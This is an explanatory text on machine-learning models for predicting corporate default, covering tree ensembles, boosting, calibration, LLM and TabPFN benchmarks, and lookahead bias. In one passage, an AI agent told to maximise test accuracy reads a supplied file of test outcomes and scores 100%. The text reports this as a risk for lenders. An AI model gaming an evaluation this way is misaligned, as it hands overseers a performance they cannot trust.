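In 1990, Odom and Sharda trained a neural network on Altman's five ratios for 129 firms. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds them up and transforms the sum, for example by replacing negative values with zero. The last layer turns the results into a probability. With enough units, a network can approximate almost any pattern, but it needs many examples to estimate its weights. A network with 40 inputs and layers of 32, 16 and 8 units has almost 2,000 of them.

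In the 2000s researchers turned to support vector machines, which find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between failed and surviving firms. They give a firm's distance from the boundary instead of a probability, and training becomes slow with hundreds of thousands of records.

Random forests and gradient boosting, which both date from around 2001, combine many decision trees. Two fast programs, XGBoost (2016) and LightGBM (2017), made boosting practical for very large datasets.

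### How a decision tree splits firms

A decision tree sorts firms by a series of yes-or-no questions. At each step, the algorithm tries every input and every cut-off and keeps the split that best separates failures from survivors. A common measure of how mixed a group is, Gini impurity, is the chance that two firms drawn at random from the group (with replacement) had different outcomes. If a share p of the group failed, this is 2p(1 − p).

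Suppose 20 of 1,000 firms failed, which gives an impurity of 3.92%. The algorithm compares two splits:

| Split | Failures on the riskier side | Failures on the safer side | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liabilities above 80% of assets | 14 of 200 | 6 of 800 | 3.80% |
| Operating loss | 12 of 300 | 8 of 700 | 3.89% |

The tree splits the firms by liabilities, then makes the best split within each group. Among the firms with high liabilities, 10 of the 80 loss-makers failed (12.5%), compared with 4 of the 120 profitable firms (3.3%). Among the rest, 2 of the 220 loss-makers failed (0.9%), compared with 4 of the 580 profitable firms (0.7%). Losses therefore raise the predicted risk mainly when liabilities are high. The example firm, with liabilities of 70% and an operating profit, belongs to the last group and gets a PD of 0.7%.

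A single decision tree is unreliable. If it keeps splitting the data until each final group (a leaf) contains one firm, every predicted probability of default (PD) is either 0% or 100%. Small changes in the data can also change the first split and everything below it.

### Random forests average many trees

A random forest grows hundreds of trees and averages their predictions. Each tree is built from its own sample of the training records, drawn with replacement, and the input used at each split is chosen from a few randomly selected ones.

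Choosing inputs at random matters because averaging removes only the errors that trees do not share. Suppose each tree's PD for a firm has an error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the errors of any two trees have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 500 trees reduces the standard deviation only to about 7 points. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation falls to about 3 points.

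### One step of gradient boosting

Gradient boosting grows small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of failure. If the base rate is 1%, every firm starts at ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99), or −4.60.

Suppose the first tree has a leaf with 50 firms, of which 5 failed. At a PD of 1%, the model expected only 0.5 failures. The leaf's value is the number of unexpected failures divided by the sum of PD × (1 − PD) over its firms:

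leaf value = (5 − 0.5) ÷ (50 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 4.5 ÷ 0.495 = 9.09

Adding all of this would raise the log-odds to 4.50 and the PD to 99%, although only 10% of these firms failed. The formula is an approximation that works for small steps, so the builder multiplies each value by a learning rate. At a rate of 0.1:

new log-odds = −4.60 + 0.1 × 9.09 = −3.69

new PD = 1 ÷ (1 + e^3.69) ≈ 2.4%

If the second tree puts the same 50 firms together, the model now predicts 1.2 failures among them. The leaf's value falls to 3.2 and the PD rises to 3.3%. A third such tree raises the PD to 4.1%, and the increases shrink as it approaches 10%. The PD falls for firms in leaves with fewer failures than predicted.

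By default, XGBoost adds 1 to the denominator, which would reduce the leaf value from 9.09 to 3.01. It also rejects any leaf whose denominator before this addition is below 1. At a PD of 1%, a leaf therefore needs just over 100 firms, so XGBoost would not create this one. Builders who model rare failures should check both settings.

### Limits on depth and the number of trees

A boosted model can keep adding trees until it has memorised its training data. To prevent this, the builder tests the model on separate validation data during training and stops adding trees when the results no longer improve.

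Depth is the number of successive splits in a tree. A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 leaves and can combine at most three inputs along any one path, while a tree of depth 7 can have 128 leaves. If the training data contain 300 failures, 128 leaves would hold an average of just over two failures each. For XGBoost, *V4FinBench* reports a search over 18 combinations of depth (3, 5 or 7), learning rate (0.05, 0.1 or 0.2) and number of trees (100 or 200). A lender with few failures in its validation data could easily pick a combination that scored well by chance instead of the one that predicts best on new companies.

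### Monotonic constraints

A flexible model can wrongly associate more debt with lower risk because of chance patterns in its training data. Suppose 3 of 150 firms with liabilities between 60% and 70% of assets failed (2.0%), but only 1 of 120 firms with liabilities between 70% and 80% did (0.8%). If both groups had a true failure rate of 1.5%, the second group would still have at most one failure nearly half the time. Without a constraint on how it uses debt, the model could lower a firm's predicted probability of default when its debt rose.

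A monotonic constraint prevents this. The builder specifies that the PD may never fall as liabilities rise, and the program rejects any split that would give the more indebted side a lower value. It also limits the values of later splits so that they cannot reverse this order. The rule applies only while the other inputs stay the same. If the example firm took out a long-term loan of 10 million and kept the cash, its liabilities would rise from 70% to 73% of assets, but its PD could still fall because its working capital would rise from 10% to 18% of assets.

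Constraining predicted risk to only rise or only fall with a variable does harm if the true relationship changes direction. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Cascarino, Moscatelli and Parlapiano (2022) examined a random forest trained on Italian companies and found a U-shaped link between sales growth and default. For a firm whose sales had grown by 75%, that growth added 0.33 percentage points to the forest's estimated probability of default but subtracted 0.28 points from a logistic regression's estimate. They suggest that very fast growth often follows an unusually bad year, so it can indicate an unstable business. Requiring faster growth to mean lower risk would remove this warning from the model.

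They also found that the PD did not consistently rise or fall as the ratio of interest expenses to cash flow increased. Such ratios can mislead when the denominator is negative. A firm with interest of 2 million and a cash flow of −1 million has a ratio of −2, which looks better than a healthy firm's 0.2. The builder should invert the ratio before constraining it, so that the weak firm has −0.5 and the healthy one 5.

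### Missing values

Logistic regression needs a number for every input, so model builders often fill gaps with the median. This makes a firm that did not report a figure look typical on that measure. All three borrowers that Cascarino and colleagues use as examples have exactly the median ratios of net debt to equity and net debt to operating earnings, which suggests that the researchers filled gaps with medians. Adding an input that marks each filled gap would record which figures were missing.

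XGBoost can train on data with missing values without filling them in. At each split, it tries sending firms with a missing value down each branch and keeps the direction that better fits the outcomes. This helps with inputs that many firms lack. In *Checking account activity and credit default risk of enterprises* (2017), the researchers dropped three inputs from their random forest and logistic regression because most of the values were missing.

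Missing values in a company's accounts can themselves predict distress, and *Machine Learning for Zombie Hunting* (2023) uses them as predictors alongside the reported figures. Such predictions can become unreliable if the reason for the missing values changes. If failing firms used to omit a figure and a new law then lets all small firms omit it, the model will rate healthy small firms as risky.

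### Class weights or artificial failures

When only 1% of firms fail, survivors dominate the error that training tries to reduce. Builders commonly respond in one of three ways:

- **Class weights** make each failure count more. With a weight of 99, the 100 failures among 10,000 firms count as much as the 9,900 survivors.
- **Undersampling** discards survivors. Equal groups would leave only 100 of the 9,900.
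- **Oversampling** adds failures, either as copies or as artificial firms.

Giving each failure a weight of 99 changes the error as much as including it 99 times, but it adds no records, so copies of test firms cannot end up in the training set. All three methods raise the predicted PDs far above the true rates, so the builder has to correct them afterwards.

With accounting ratios, an artificial failure that SMOTE places between two real ones may be a company that could not exist:

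| | Sales ÷ assets | Profit ÷ sales | Profit ÷ assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed firm A | 2.0 | −10% | −20% |
| Failed firm B | 0.5 | 2% | 1% |
| Artificial firm, halfway | 1.25 | −4% | −9.5% |

The third ratio should be the product of the first two, which for the artificial firm is −5%.

Ampomah and colleagues compared three variants of SMOTE on the public Taiwanese data. Two gave higher specificity, while the third, which also deletes records that resemble the opposite group, caught more failures. With the third variant, their best single model had a sensitivity of 86% and wrongly flagged about 16% of surviving firms. That sensitivity corresponds to catching 44 of 51 failures, so a single firm would change it by about 2 percentage points. Lowering the cut-off also catches more failures and raises more false alarms, and comparing resampling methods only with each other cannot show whether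 a lower cut-off would have worked as well.

*Checking account activity and credit default risk of enterprises* reports that a random forest whose trees were trained on balanced samples beat one whose trees were not. In the cross-validation study described earlier, however, oversampling made results on the Taiwanese data worse. Weights and resampling add no information about real failures, and their effects vary, so it makes sense to train first on the original data and set the cut-off from the lender's costs, then keep weights or resampling only if they improve the ranking on untouched validation data.

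### Barboza's forest and the US benchmark

Barboza, Kimura and Altman (2017) compared machine learning with older methods on North American firms from 1985 to 2013. They used Altman's five ratios and six other measures, including growth and operating margin. A random forest classified 87% of test cases correctly, compared with 69% for logistic regression and 50% for discriminant analysis. These figures depend on each model's cut-off as well as its ability to rank firms, so the 18-point gap probably overstates the forest's advantage over logistic regression. Using Italian loan records, Aliaj, Anagnostopoulos and Piersanti also found in *Firms Default Prediction with Machine Learning* (2020) that combinations of decision trees did best.

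Barboza's sample had 582 bankruptcies. Alanis, Chava and Shah collected 2,585, among 131,261 yearly records of US listed firms from 1969 to 2019, for *Benchmarking Machine Learning Models to Predict Corporate Bankruptcy*. They forecast each year from 1990 to 2019 using earlier data and added groups of inputs in turn. Their baselines were two logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights. LASSO can set weights to exactly zero, while ridge only shrinks them. The table shows the AUC of five of their models:

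| Inputs | LASSO | Ridge | Neural network, three layers | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to default and industry | 0.551 | 0.563 | 0.779 | 0.833 | 0.837 |
| Adding accounts | 0.646 | 0.574 | 0.853 | 0.896 | 0.907 |
| Adding share-price data | 0.841 | 0.812 | 0.894 | 0.906 | 0.916 |
| Adding industry conditions and the economy | 0.852 | 0.847 | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.915 |

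XGBoost's AUC is 0.063 higher than LASSO's, but the first row suggests that something was wrong with the baselines. The logistic regression in that row uses distance to default, yet its AUC is 0.55, barely better than chance. It should rank firms about as well as distance to default does by itself, and a simple version of that measure had an AUC of 0.87 in KMV's tests.

Extreme values are a likely cause of the gap between XGBoost and LASSO. Half of the firms had a distance to default between 1.9 and 7.0, but the standard deviation was 35. A few huge values can push the weight on an input towards zero, so that the ranking depends on industry labels instead. Trees are largely unaffected because they use only the order of the values. Capping extreme ratios before fitting a logistic regression is routine and would probably have closed part of the gap. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009,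 XGBoost's lead over LASSO was only 0.029.

The results for the survival random forest, a version that also uses the time until failure, are harder to interpret. Its AUC was 0.872 for 1990–2019 but 0.969 for 2000–2019, when it had less history to train on. The next largest rise was 0.036, for ridge. Alanis, Chava and Shah recommend the survival random forest partly because it made the largest profit in a simulated market where each loan went to the model that set the lowest interest rate. It made 62% of the loans and earned a 5.1% return on them. The other models earned between 4.7% and 6.3%, so its larger profit came from volume. In such a market, a model gains volume by giving firms low PDs, whether or not those PDs are accurate.

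### Central European and Italian companies

*V4FinBench* covers 1.1 million yearly company records from Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. In predicting distress one year ahead, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.918 for a random forest, 0.903 for logistic regression and 0.901 for a neural network. With cut-offs chosen on validation data, 14% of the firms flagged by XGBoost became distressed, compared with 7% of those flagged by logistic regression.

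The definition of distress probably gave tree-based models an advantage. A firm counts as distressed if it has negative equity, negative operating earnings before depreciation and a ratio of current assets to current liabilities below 0.6. A tree with three splits can reproduce this rule exactly from the same year's accounts, while a logistic regression can only approximate it. The advantage is weaker when predicting distress a year ahead, but may not disappear. A bank's default records follow no such formula, so a bank could well gain less from boosting.

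Researchers at the Bank of Italy have better labels because Italy's credit register records which loans go bad. In *Corporate default forecasting with machine learning*, Moscatelli, Narizzano and colleagues (2019) found that machine-learning models ranked firms by default risk substantially better than logistic regression when both used only the firms' financial accounts. The advantage shrank when they added credit-register data, such as how much of its available credit a firm had used, and became negligible in small samples. Lending based on the machine-learning ratings would have directed more credit to safer and larger borrowers and reduced losses.

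*Credit Risk Assessment with Stacked Machine Learning* (Columba, Cugliari and Di Virgilio, 2026) tested newer methods against the statistical model the central bank uses to assess companies whose loans banks pledge as collateral. Neural networks ranked firms better than that model, tree-based models did better still, and stacking, in which a further model combines the predictions of the others, did best. According to *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), a summary by the consultancy iason, the data contained more than 2.5 million observations from 2014 to 2023, and stacking helped most during and after the pandemic.

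Complex models do not always outperform simpler ones. Zedda (2024), in *Credit scoring*, found that XGBoost and logistic regression performed similarly on 35,535 cases from small and medium-sized Italian firms, and that the choice of cut-off mattered more than the choice of model.

### Better algorithms or better data

The gain from tree-based models depends largely on the inputs:

| Inputs | Source | Gain in discrimination over the simpler model |
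|---|---|---|
| Accounts and company details, central Europe | *V4FinBench* | 3.8 points of AUC |
| Accounts, Italian companies | iason | 2.3 to 3.3 points |
| Credit behaviour, Italian companies | iason | 0.5 to 1.5 points |
| Account histories, Danish retail borrowers | Brunholm and colleagues | About 0.4 points of AUC |

The Italian figures may be on a different scale from the others. If they refer to the accuracy ratio, the gains in AUC are half as large.

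Cascarino and colleagues trained a random forest and a logistic regression on 24 financial measures and 8 measures of credit behaviour. Both models relied most on how much of its available credit a firm had drawn, but the forest made much more use of the financial measures. Default risk rose sharply when cash fell below 25% of short-term debt, and a linear model misses such a threshold. The logistic regression relied mainly on a few credit measures whose link to default was close to linear, so a more flexible model helped less with those measures. Machine learning may therefore help most with young or small firms that have little credit history.

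Credit data is valuable partly because it is more recent than company accounts. In the same study, the accounts were 12 months old at the time of the forecast and the credit data was two months old. A lender might get much of the benefit by collecting its borrowers' accounts sooner.

New data can improve a model more than a new algorithm. In the US benchmark, adding company accounts raised XGBoost's AUC by 0.070, which was more than XGBoost's final lead over LASSO. Brunholm and colleagues kept logistic regression but replaced monthly summaries with each borrower's daily balances and credit limits. This raised the AUC more than twice as much as switching to XGBoost did. *Machine Learning for the Unlisted* (Bitetto, Filomeni and Modina, 2025) added market information from listed peers to default models for 10,136 Italian firms without traded shares.

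A lender that has only financial statements, but whose data include many thousands of company failures, can expect a worthwhile gain from boosting, perhaps 2 to 4 points of AUC. A lender that already has current payment data should expect a point or less, and would probably do better to look for new data before trying boosting.

### When a simpler model is enough

In the earlier tests on US annual reports, when AUC rose by 0.046, the share of bankruptcies found in the tenth of firms ranked riskiest rose by 15 percentage points, or roughly 3 points per 0.01 of AUC. Suppose a small bank has 500 applicants a year for loans of 1 million each, of whom 1% would default, and it refuses the riskiest tenth. At that rate, an increase of 0.01 in AUC would catch about 0.15 more defaults a year. Each default caught would save the bank 450,000 and earn it a margin of 15,000 from lending to a sound firm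 instead, so the increase would be worth about 70,000 a year. That may not cover the cost of building, checking and explaining a more complex model. A bank with 10,000 applicants a year for loans of 10 million each would gain about 14 million a year from the same increase.

The small bank would also struggle to confirm the gain, since it would see about five defaults a year. Complex models may need more frequent checks too, given how much worse XGBoost performed in later years in the corporate tests in *DefaultGNN*.

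Builders can often get part of the benefit of complex tree models from simpler ones. Cascarino and colleagues suggest using a random forest to find thresholds and then adding them to a logistic regression as inputs, such as one that equals 1 when cash is below 25% of short-term debt. Builders can also limit boosted trees to a single split each. Every tree then uses one input, so the builder can draw each input's total effect as a curve and check it with loan officers. Allowing two splits lets the model account for combinations of inputs, such as high debt with losses. Monotonic constraints can be used with one or two splits.

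Fewer inputs also make a model easier to check. With only eight inputs, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.912 in the US tests for 2000–2019, compared with 0.929 with all the financial and economic data.

A simpler model can be too rigid for some tasks. Scaglioni (2026) found that a random forest's probabilities of default for European companies responded more strongly than a logistic regression's in stress tests, which estimate losses in a hypothetical recession. The stronger response is not necessarily more accurate, because a tree treats all values beyond its last split alike and so cannot distinguish the worst recession in its training data from an even worse one.

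The Bank of Italy's researchers concluded that machine learning could not fully replace the existing model because machine-learning predictions are hard to interpret. They proposed using both, so that analysts could examine the firms on which the two disagree.

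## Using text and pretrained models

Documents can also give a lender new data. A company's annual report may reveal trouble that its ratios do not yet show, such as a loan it must refinance next spring, a broken loan condition that its bank has waived, or a customer that accounts for half of sales. News stories may report such problems between annual reports.

A bank's loan files also contain notes by loan officers who have visited the borrower. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) describes how these visits let officers check an application and see the business first-hand. Officers can still miss the risk of default. One wrote that "no obvious factors might affect his willingness to repay" about a borrower who later defaulted. The length of a note may also be informative, because borrowers who stress their strengths tend to get longer assessments than those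 who reveal little.

### From words to inputs

The simplest way to turn text into a number is to count words from a list. The Loughran–McDonald dictionary, which finance researchers often use, lists words that are negative or express uncertainty in company reports. A 20,000-word report with 300 negative words has 15 per 1,000. Anyone can check the count, but a simple count gives the same result for "an event of default" and "no event of default".

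A learned representation can distinguish these phrases. A language model converts each passage into a few hundred numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings, and the default model uses these as inputs. According to *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026), early researchers counted features such as spelling errors and emotional words in borrowers' loan descriptions. In 2021 researchers first applied BERT, a language model that takes each word's context into account, to loan officers' assessments. The individual numbers in a learned representation are hard to interpret, and a few dozen failures are too few to estimate hundreds of weights reliably.

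A lender can also give a large language model a company's accounts or report and ask for a probability of default. This needs no training data, but the lender still needs past or future outcomes to check how accurate the estimates are.

### A distress score for annual reports

Zhang and colleagues built a word list specifically for bankruptcy. It covers five themes: liquidity, debt and refinancing, worsening operations, restructuring and legal trouble, and fragile business relationships. Each severe phrase, such as "substantial doubt" about the company's survival, earns 4 points. Moderate phrases earn 2 and mild ones 1, while reassuring phrases subtract 1.5. A phrase counts at most once per paragraph and three times per report, which limits the effect of standard legal wording. The points for each theme then become a score from 0 to 100:

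theme score = 100 × (1 − e^(−0.28 × points))

Suppose the example firm's report contains one severe liquidity phrase, two moderate ones and one reassuring one. The liquidity theme then gets 4 + 4 − 1.5 = 6.5 points, which gives it a score of 84. If two moderate phrases about debt give the debt theme a score of 67 and the other three themes score zero, the average of the five is about 30.

The researchers added this score to a logistic regression on size, debt, liquidity, profitability and operating cash flow. They compared it with a score based on the Loughran–McDonald dictionary, using held-back reports that preceded 34 bankruptcies:

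| Inputs | AUC | Bankruptcies in the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Five accounting measures | 0.832 | 15 of 34 |
| Adding the general word score | 0.860 | 17 of 34 |
| Adding the distress score | 0.902 | 22 of 34 |

The distress score raised AUC by 0.070, with a 95% range of 0.035 to 0.111. The gain was no smaller when the researchers excluded bankruptcies in the first 30 days after the report, so the score does more than identify companies about to file. In the tests on later years described above, the gain was 0.046, which is a better guide to what a lender could expect.

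Even that figure may be too high, because the accounting model was weak. Debt is 25.0% of assets in at least half of the records, which suggests that the researchers filled gaps with a constant. Net losses averaged almost nine times assets, although the median company roughly broke even. With such extreme values, the fitted model made almost no use of profitability. A simplified version of Ohlson's score, calculated from the same data, had an AUC of 0.45, worse than chance. The text would probably have added less to a model with cleaner accounting data or share prices.

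### Llama and TabPFN against boosted trees

In *Are Foundation Models Useful for Bankruptcy Prediction?*, Kostrzewa, Furman and colleagues (2025) tested two pretrained models on more than a million yearly records of central European companies. The first was Llama-3.3-70B, a general language model from Meta. The researchers wrote out each company's figures as text and asked the model for a yes-or-no prediction and a probability, either without examples or after showing it ten distressed and ten sound companies.

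The second was TabPFN, which its developers trained on large numbers of artificial tables. A user gives it labelled records together with new ones, and it predicts outcomes for the new records without further training. Because it worked best with fewer than 10,000 records, the researchers first used a decision tree to divide the companies into smaller groups.

All models faced the same 20,000 test records at each horizon. The table shows the AUC of five of them:

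| Model | Same year | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.891 |
| Logistic regression | 0.983 | 0.952 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | 0.987 | 0.951 | 0.800 | 0.823 | 0.771 |
| Llama, no examples | 0.945 | 0.914 | 0.796 | 0.823 | 0.782 |
| Llama, 20 examples | 0.966 | 0.932 | 0.817 | 0.807 | 0.780 |

Llama ranked companies surprisingly well for a model with no training on the task, but it never beat logistic regression. The one-year-ahead test contained only about 61 distressed companies, so the exact differences in performance are uncertain.

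Llama's probabilities were a bigger problem than its ranking. They clustered around 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, although only 0.3% of the companies became distressed a year later. Even a PD of 10% is more than 30 times that rate and well above the 3.2% cut-off for the example loan, so a bank that used these PDs would refuse almost everyone. The bank also could not pick its 50 riskiest borrowers if hundreds shared the same PD.

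The researchers also object to the computing time. Scoring the 20,000 companies took XGBoost less than a hundredth of a second, TabPFN 24 seconds and Llama about an hour and a half. This difference would matter for millions of records, but a bank could easily rescore 20,000 borrowers overnight.

The comparison has two faults that probably favour the trained models. First, the label was the same three-ratio rule as in *V4FinBench*, and at least two of the ratios were also inputs. A trained model could learn this rule from the labels, but Llama without examples could not. Second, Llama was already dated, and the researchers note that stronger models were available and might do better.

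### TabPFN with better-chosen examples

The same group reached a different conclusion about TabPFN six months later. For *V4FinBench*, they fine-tuned the model by continuing its training on the company data, and they changed which records it received as examples. A random sample of 10,000 would include only about 30 distressed companies, so they used a much higher share of distressed companies and chose sound ones that represented the different types in the data.

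This raised TabPFN's AUC for predicting distress one year ahead from 0.911 to 0.944, about level with XGBoost's 0.941. For distress three years ahead, its AUC rose from 0.834 to 0.888, compared with 0.878 for XGBoost. So the choice of examples mattered more than the choice between the two models. After this training, TabPFN's AUC on US listed companies also rose, from 0.818 to 0.842.

The group fine-tuned a smaller language model, Llama-3-8B, but it performed poorly. Its AUC one year ahead was 0.568, compared with 0.937 for XGBoost on the same records. But the 16,000 training records contained only about 50 distressed companies, so this result is weak evidence of what a language model could learn from more data.

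*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions on 14 loan datasets, many of which cover consumer loans. TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764, without tuning. The best conventional model, a carefully tuned boosting program called CatBoost, had 0.750.

TabPFN-3's lead grew when defaults were rare. When the researchers removed defaults from six large datasets until only 0.25% of borrowers defaulted, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.718, compared with 0.683 for CatBoost and 0.689 for logistic regression. This could help banks that lend to large companies and see few defaults. However, CatBoost ran without tuning in that experiment, and none of the main tests held back data from a later period for testing. TabPFN-3 also predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, so a lender would have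 to correct the model's PDs before using them for pricing.

### Simulated companies with known PDs

Real data show whether a company defaulted, but not its true PD. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies so that the true PD is known. In its credit-risk world, a company defaults if its cash generation, cash buffer and new borrowing, plus a random adjustment, fall short of its debt service and the principal due. The language model receives a short memo about the company that omits the cash buffer.

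Suppose a memo describes a company in a steady economy with moderate cash generation (5 units), no access to refinancing worth counting (0) and 8 units to pay. Among such companies, the hidden buffer and the chance of default are as follows:

| Cash buffer | Share of companies | Total resources | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 6 | 97% |
| 3 | 27% | 8 | 12% |
| 5 | 25% | 10 | 3% |

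The chances in the last column come from the random adjustment, which is zero 76% of the time. The exact PD, given the memo, is

0.48 × 0.97 + 0.27 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.03 ≈ 51%

The researchers compared each model's answer with this exact figure using KL divergence, which is zero only when the two match. If the true PD is 10%, an answer of 20% has a divergence of 0.04, while an answer of 1% has a divergence of 0.14.

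In a test of 16 models on sale in October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic, had the lowest average error in credit risk. Each model was given 25 example memos with their outcomes. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's list price, reading the examples and one memo cost about 1.5 cents per company. Half of the 16 were "decision models", which return a probability directly instead of writing text. The cheapest, Perplexity Decider, cost a hundredth as much as Claude Sonnet 5.5 per unit of text.

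In a separate comparison, both models tested, the decision model Jev and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, gave better credit-risk answers when they were given more examples. But when Luna predicted whether a journal or conference would accept a paper, its error doubled as the number of examples rose from zero to 50.

These results show which models handle uncertainty well in an artificial setting, but not how well they would predict real defaults. The memos use fixed phrases and already rate cash generation as weak, moderate or strong, whereas readers of a real report have to judge that themselves. About 21% of the simulated companies default, many times the usual rate among borrowers.

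Lenders that let an AI agent build their models risk getting one that looks up the test answers, as a further experiment showed. The researchers gave an agent 50 training memos and a file with the test outcomes, and told it to maximise accuracy on that test. In one credit-risk trial, the agent's program looked up the answers and scored 100%, although the highest expected accuracy from the memos alone was 97.5%. Without the file, the same program scored 83.8%.

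### When a model has already seen the outcome

A language model's training text can also contain the test answers. Suppose a lender tests a current model by asking it to assess Lehman Brothers from its 2006 accounts. The model may give a high PD because it was trained on thousands of articles about the 2008 bankruptcy. This memorisation can make results on past data look far too good, but it does not affect forecasts for today's borrowers, whose outcomes are not yet known. It probably had little effect on the test of Llama on central European companies, because the inputs omitted company names.

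*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) proposes a test for lookahead bias. A model is given only a company's name, its ticker and a date, and must answer whether the share price rose or fell that day, or "unknown". Since the question contains no news, a confident answer must come from training. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when its shares soared after news of a government loan, Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of 99.99%. Across all companies, the average probability of an answer other than "unknown" dropped to almost zero for dates after December 2023, when the model's training data ended.

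The model forecast better where this recall was stronger. When the researchers asked it to predict share returns from news headlines, an increase of one standard deviation in recall strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32%. For forecasts of companies' investment from earnings calls, the figure was 12%. Both effects lost statistical significance after the training cut-off, but this is weak confirmation because recall was then close to zero for every company, leaving little variation to measure.

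A lender could adapt the method by asking the model whether a named company went bankrupt in a given year. The lender would need the probabilities the model assigns to the first word of its answer, which many commercial services do not provide. Recall may be stronger for bankruptcies than for daily share prices, because the failure of a large company stays in the news for months. It may be weaker for small firms that the press never covered.

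### Remedies and their limits

Hiding company names removes the most obvious cue, but Gao and colleagues warn that an unusual product or an exact sales figure can still identify a company. Earlier research they cite found that neither hiding names nor telling a model to ignore later events reliably prevented recall. Training can also distort forecasts even when the model doesn't remember the outcome. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes research in which ChatGPT was more optimistic and less accurate about Chinese companies than the Chinese model DeepSeek. The difference disappeared when the researchers supplied Chinese news.

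Testing only on outcomes after the training cut-off removes the problem but leaves few failures to test on. Among the US annual reports that Zhang and colleagues used, about 11 a year were followed by bankruptcy, too few to measure an AUC precisely. Each new model with a later cut-off also shortens the usable test period.

Another solution is to train models only on text from before a given date. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models, with cut-offs from 2013 to 2024. They used each model to predict share returns in the year after its cut-off, then repeated the predictions with the 2024 model, which had seen text from later years. A forecast one standard deviation higher went with a return 0.283 percentage points higher in the first test and 0.330 points higher in the second, so hindsight strengthened the relationship by about a sixth.

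These models avoid hindsight but are less capable. Each has only 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the Llama model above, and needed about 2,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. On a four-option test of academic knowledge, the 2024 model scored 24%, no better than guessing. Even if these models give poor results, a stronger model without hindsight might do better.

In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) keep the large model and correct its answers instead. They train one small model on the knowledge they want to remove and another on the knowledge they want to keep. As the large model generates text, a program lowers the probability of words that are more likely under the first small model than under the second. In their test, this greatly reduced the large model's recall of past company mergers and left its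 general ability almost intact. But the method is sensitive to the format of the answer, and the user has to know what to remove. A list of later bankruptcies would not cover everything that hints at them, such as the collapse of a borrower's main customer.

The cleanest test for a bank is to score its current borrowers, store the PDs and compare them with the defaults a year later. With 10,000 borrowers and a default rate of 1%, it would have about 100 defaults to judge the model by. The bank should also check that the same version will still be available then, because suppliers often replace language models within a year.

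## Turning scores into reliable probabilities

When a bank compares its stored PDs with later defaults, it may find that the model ranked borrowers well but gave nearly all of them the wrong PD. Several common choices make PDs too high or too low. Training on equal numbers of failed and surviving firms pushes every PD up. Random forests tend to pull PDs towards the middle, because an average of many trees rarely comes close to 0% or 100%. Boosted trees can push PDs too far apart if the model uses too many trees. Any model trained in good years will give PDs that are too low in a recession.

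### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model scores 10,000 firms, of which 100 default within the year. The analyst sorts the firms by PD and splits them into five equal groups:

| Group | Average PD | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 0.1% | 2 | 1 | 0.05% |
| Second | 0.3% | 6 | 4 | 0.20% |
| Third | 0.6% | 12 | 3 | 0.15% |
| Fourth | 1.5% | 30 | 14 | 0.70% |
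| Riskiest | 7.5% | 150 | 78 | 3.90% |

A reliability diagram plots each group's default rate against its average PD. With perfect calibration, the points lie on the diagonal. Here all five lie below it, because the PDs are about twice as high as they should be, although the AUC is a respectable 0.83. Logarithmic axes make the points easier to tell apart, since ordinary axes squeeze four of the five into a corner. The points for the safest firms are very uncertain. A group with two expected defaults a year will have none in about 14% of years and five or more in about 5%.

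Two numbers describe most of what the diagram shows:

actual log-odds = intercept + slope × predicted log-odds

The analyst estimates the calibration intercept and slope with a logistic regression that predicts default from the model's log-odds alone. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If the analyst fixes the slope at 1, the intercept for the firms in the table is −0.72, which means that the true odds of default are about half the predicted odds.

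A slope below 1 means the PDs are too far apart. The lender in the first section had two equal groups of borrowers with default rates of 0.5% and 3.5%. PDs of 0.1% and 3.9% would have the correct average of 2%, but the slope would be 0.53, and the safer firms would default five times as often as predicted. Xu (2026) points out in *Which Loans, Not How Many* that multiplying every firm's log-odds by the same positive number changes the slope but not the ranking.

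Xu predicted which US mortgage borrowers would repay early. On data from after the training period, the calibration slope was 0.76 for the boosting program LightGBM and 0.83 for a logistic model, so both models' probabilities were too spread out. These slopes are only an example, because early repayment is a different event from company default. Xu's results show why the analyst should estimate the slope and intercept together. When Xu held the intercept at an old value, the estimated slope tended to fall as the overall level of repayments rose (a correlation of −0.96), which made a change in level look like a change in slope.

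The Brier score is the average squared difference between the PD and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for survival. Lower is better. For the 10,000 firms, four sets of PDs give these scores:

| PDs | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The model's PDs, after correcting the intercept | 0.0097 |
| 1% for every firm | 0.0099 |
| The model's original PDs | 0.0100 |
| 0% for every firm | 0.0100 |

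All four scores are far below the 0.25 that a PD of 50% for every firm would give, mainly because defaults are rare. The original PDs do no better than a PD of zero for every firm, and the corrected PDs improve on a constant 1% by only about 2%. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is reported with the score from assigning every firm the base rate.

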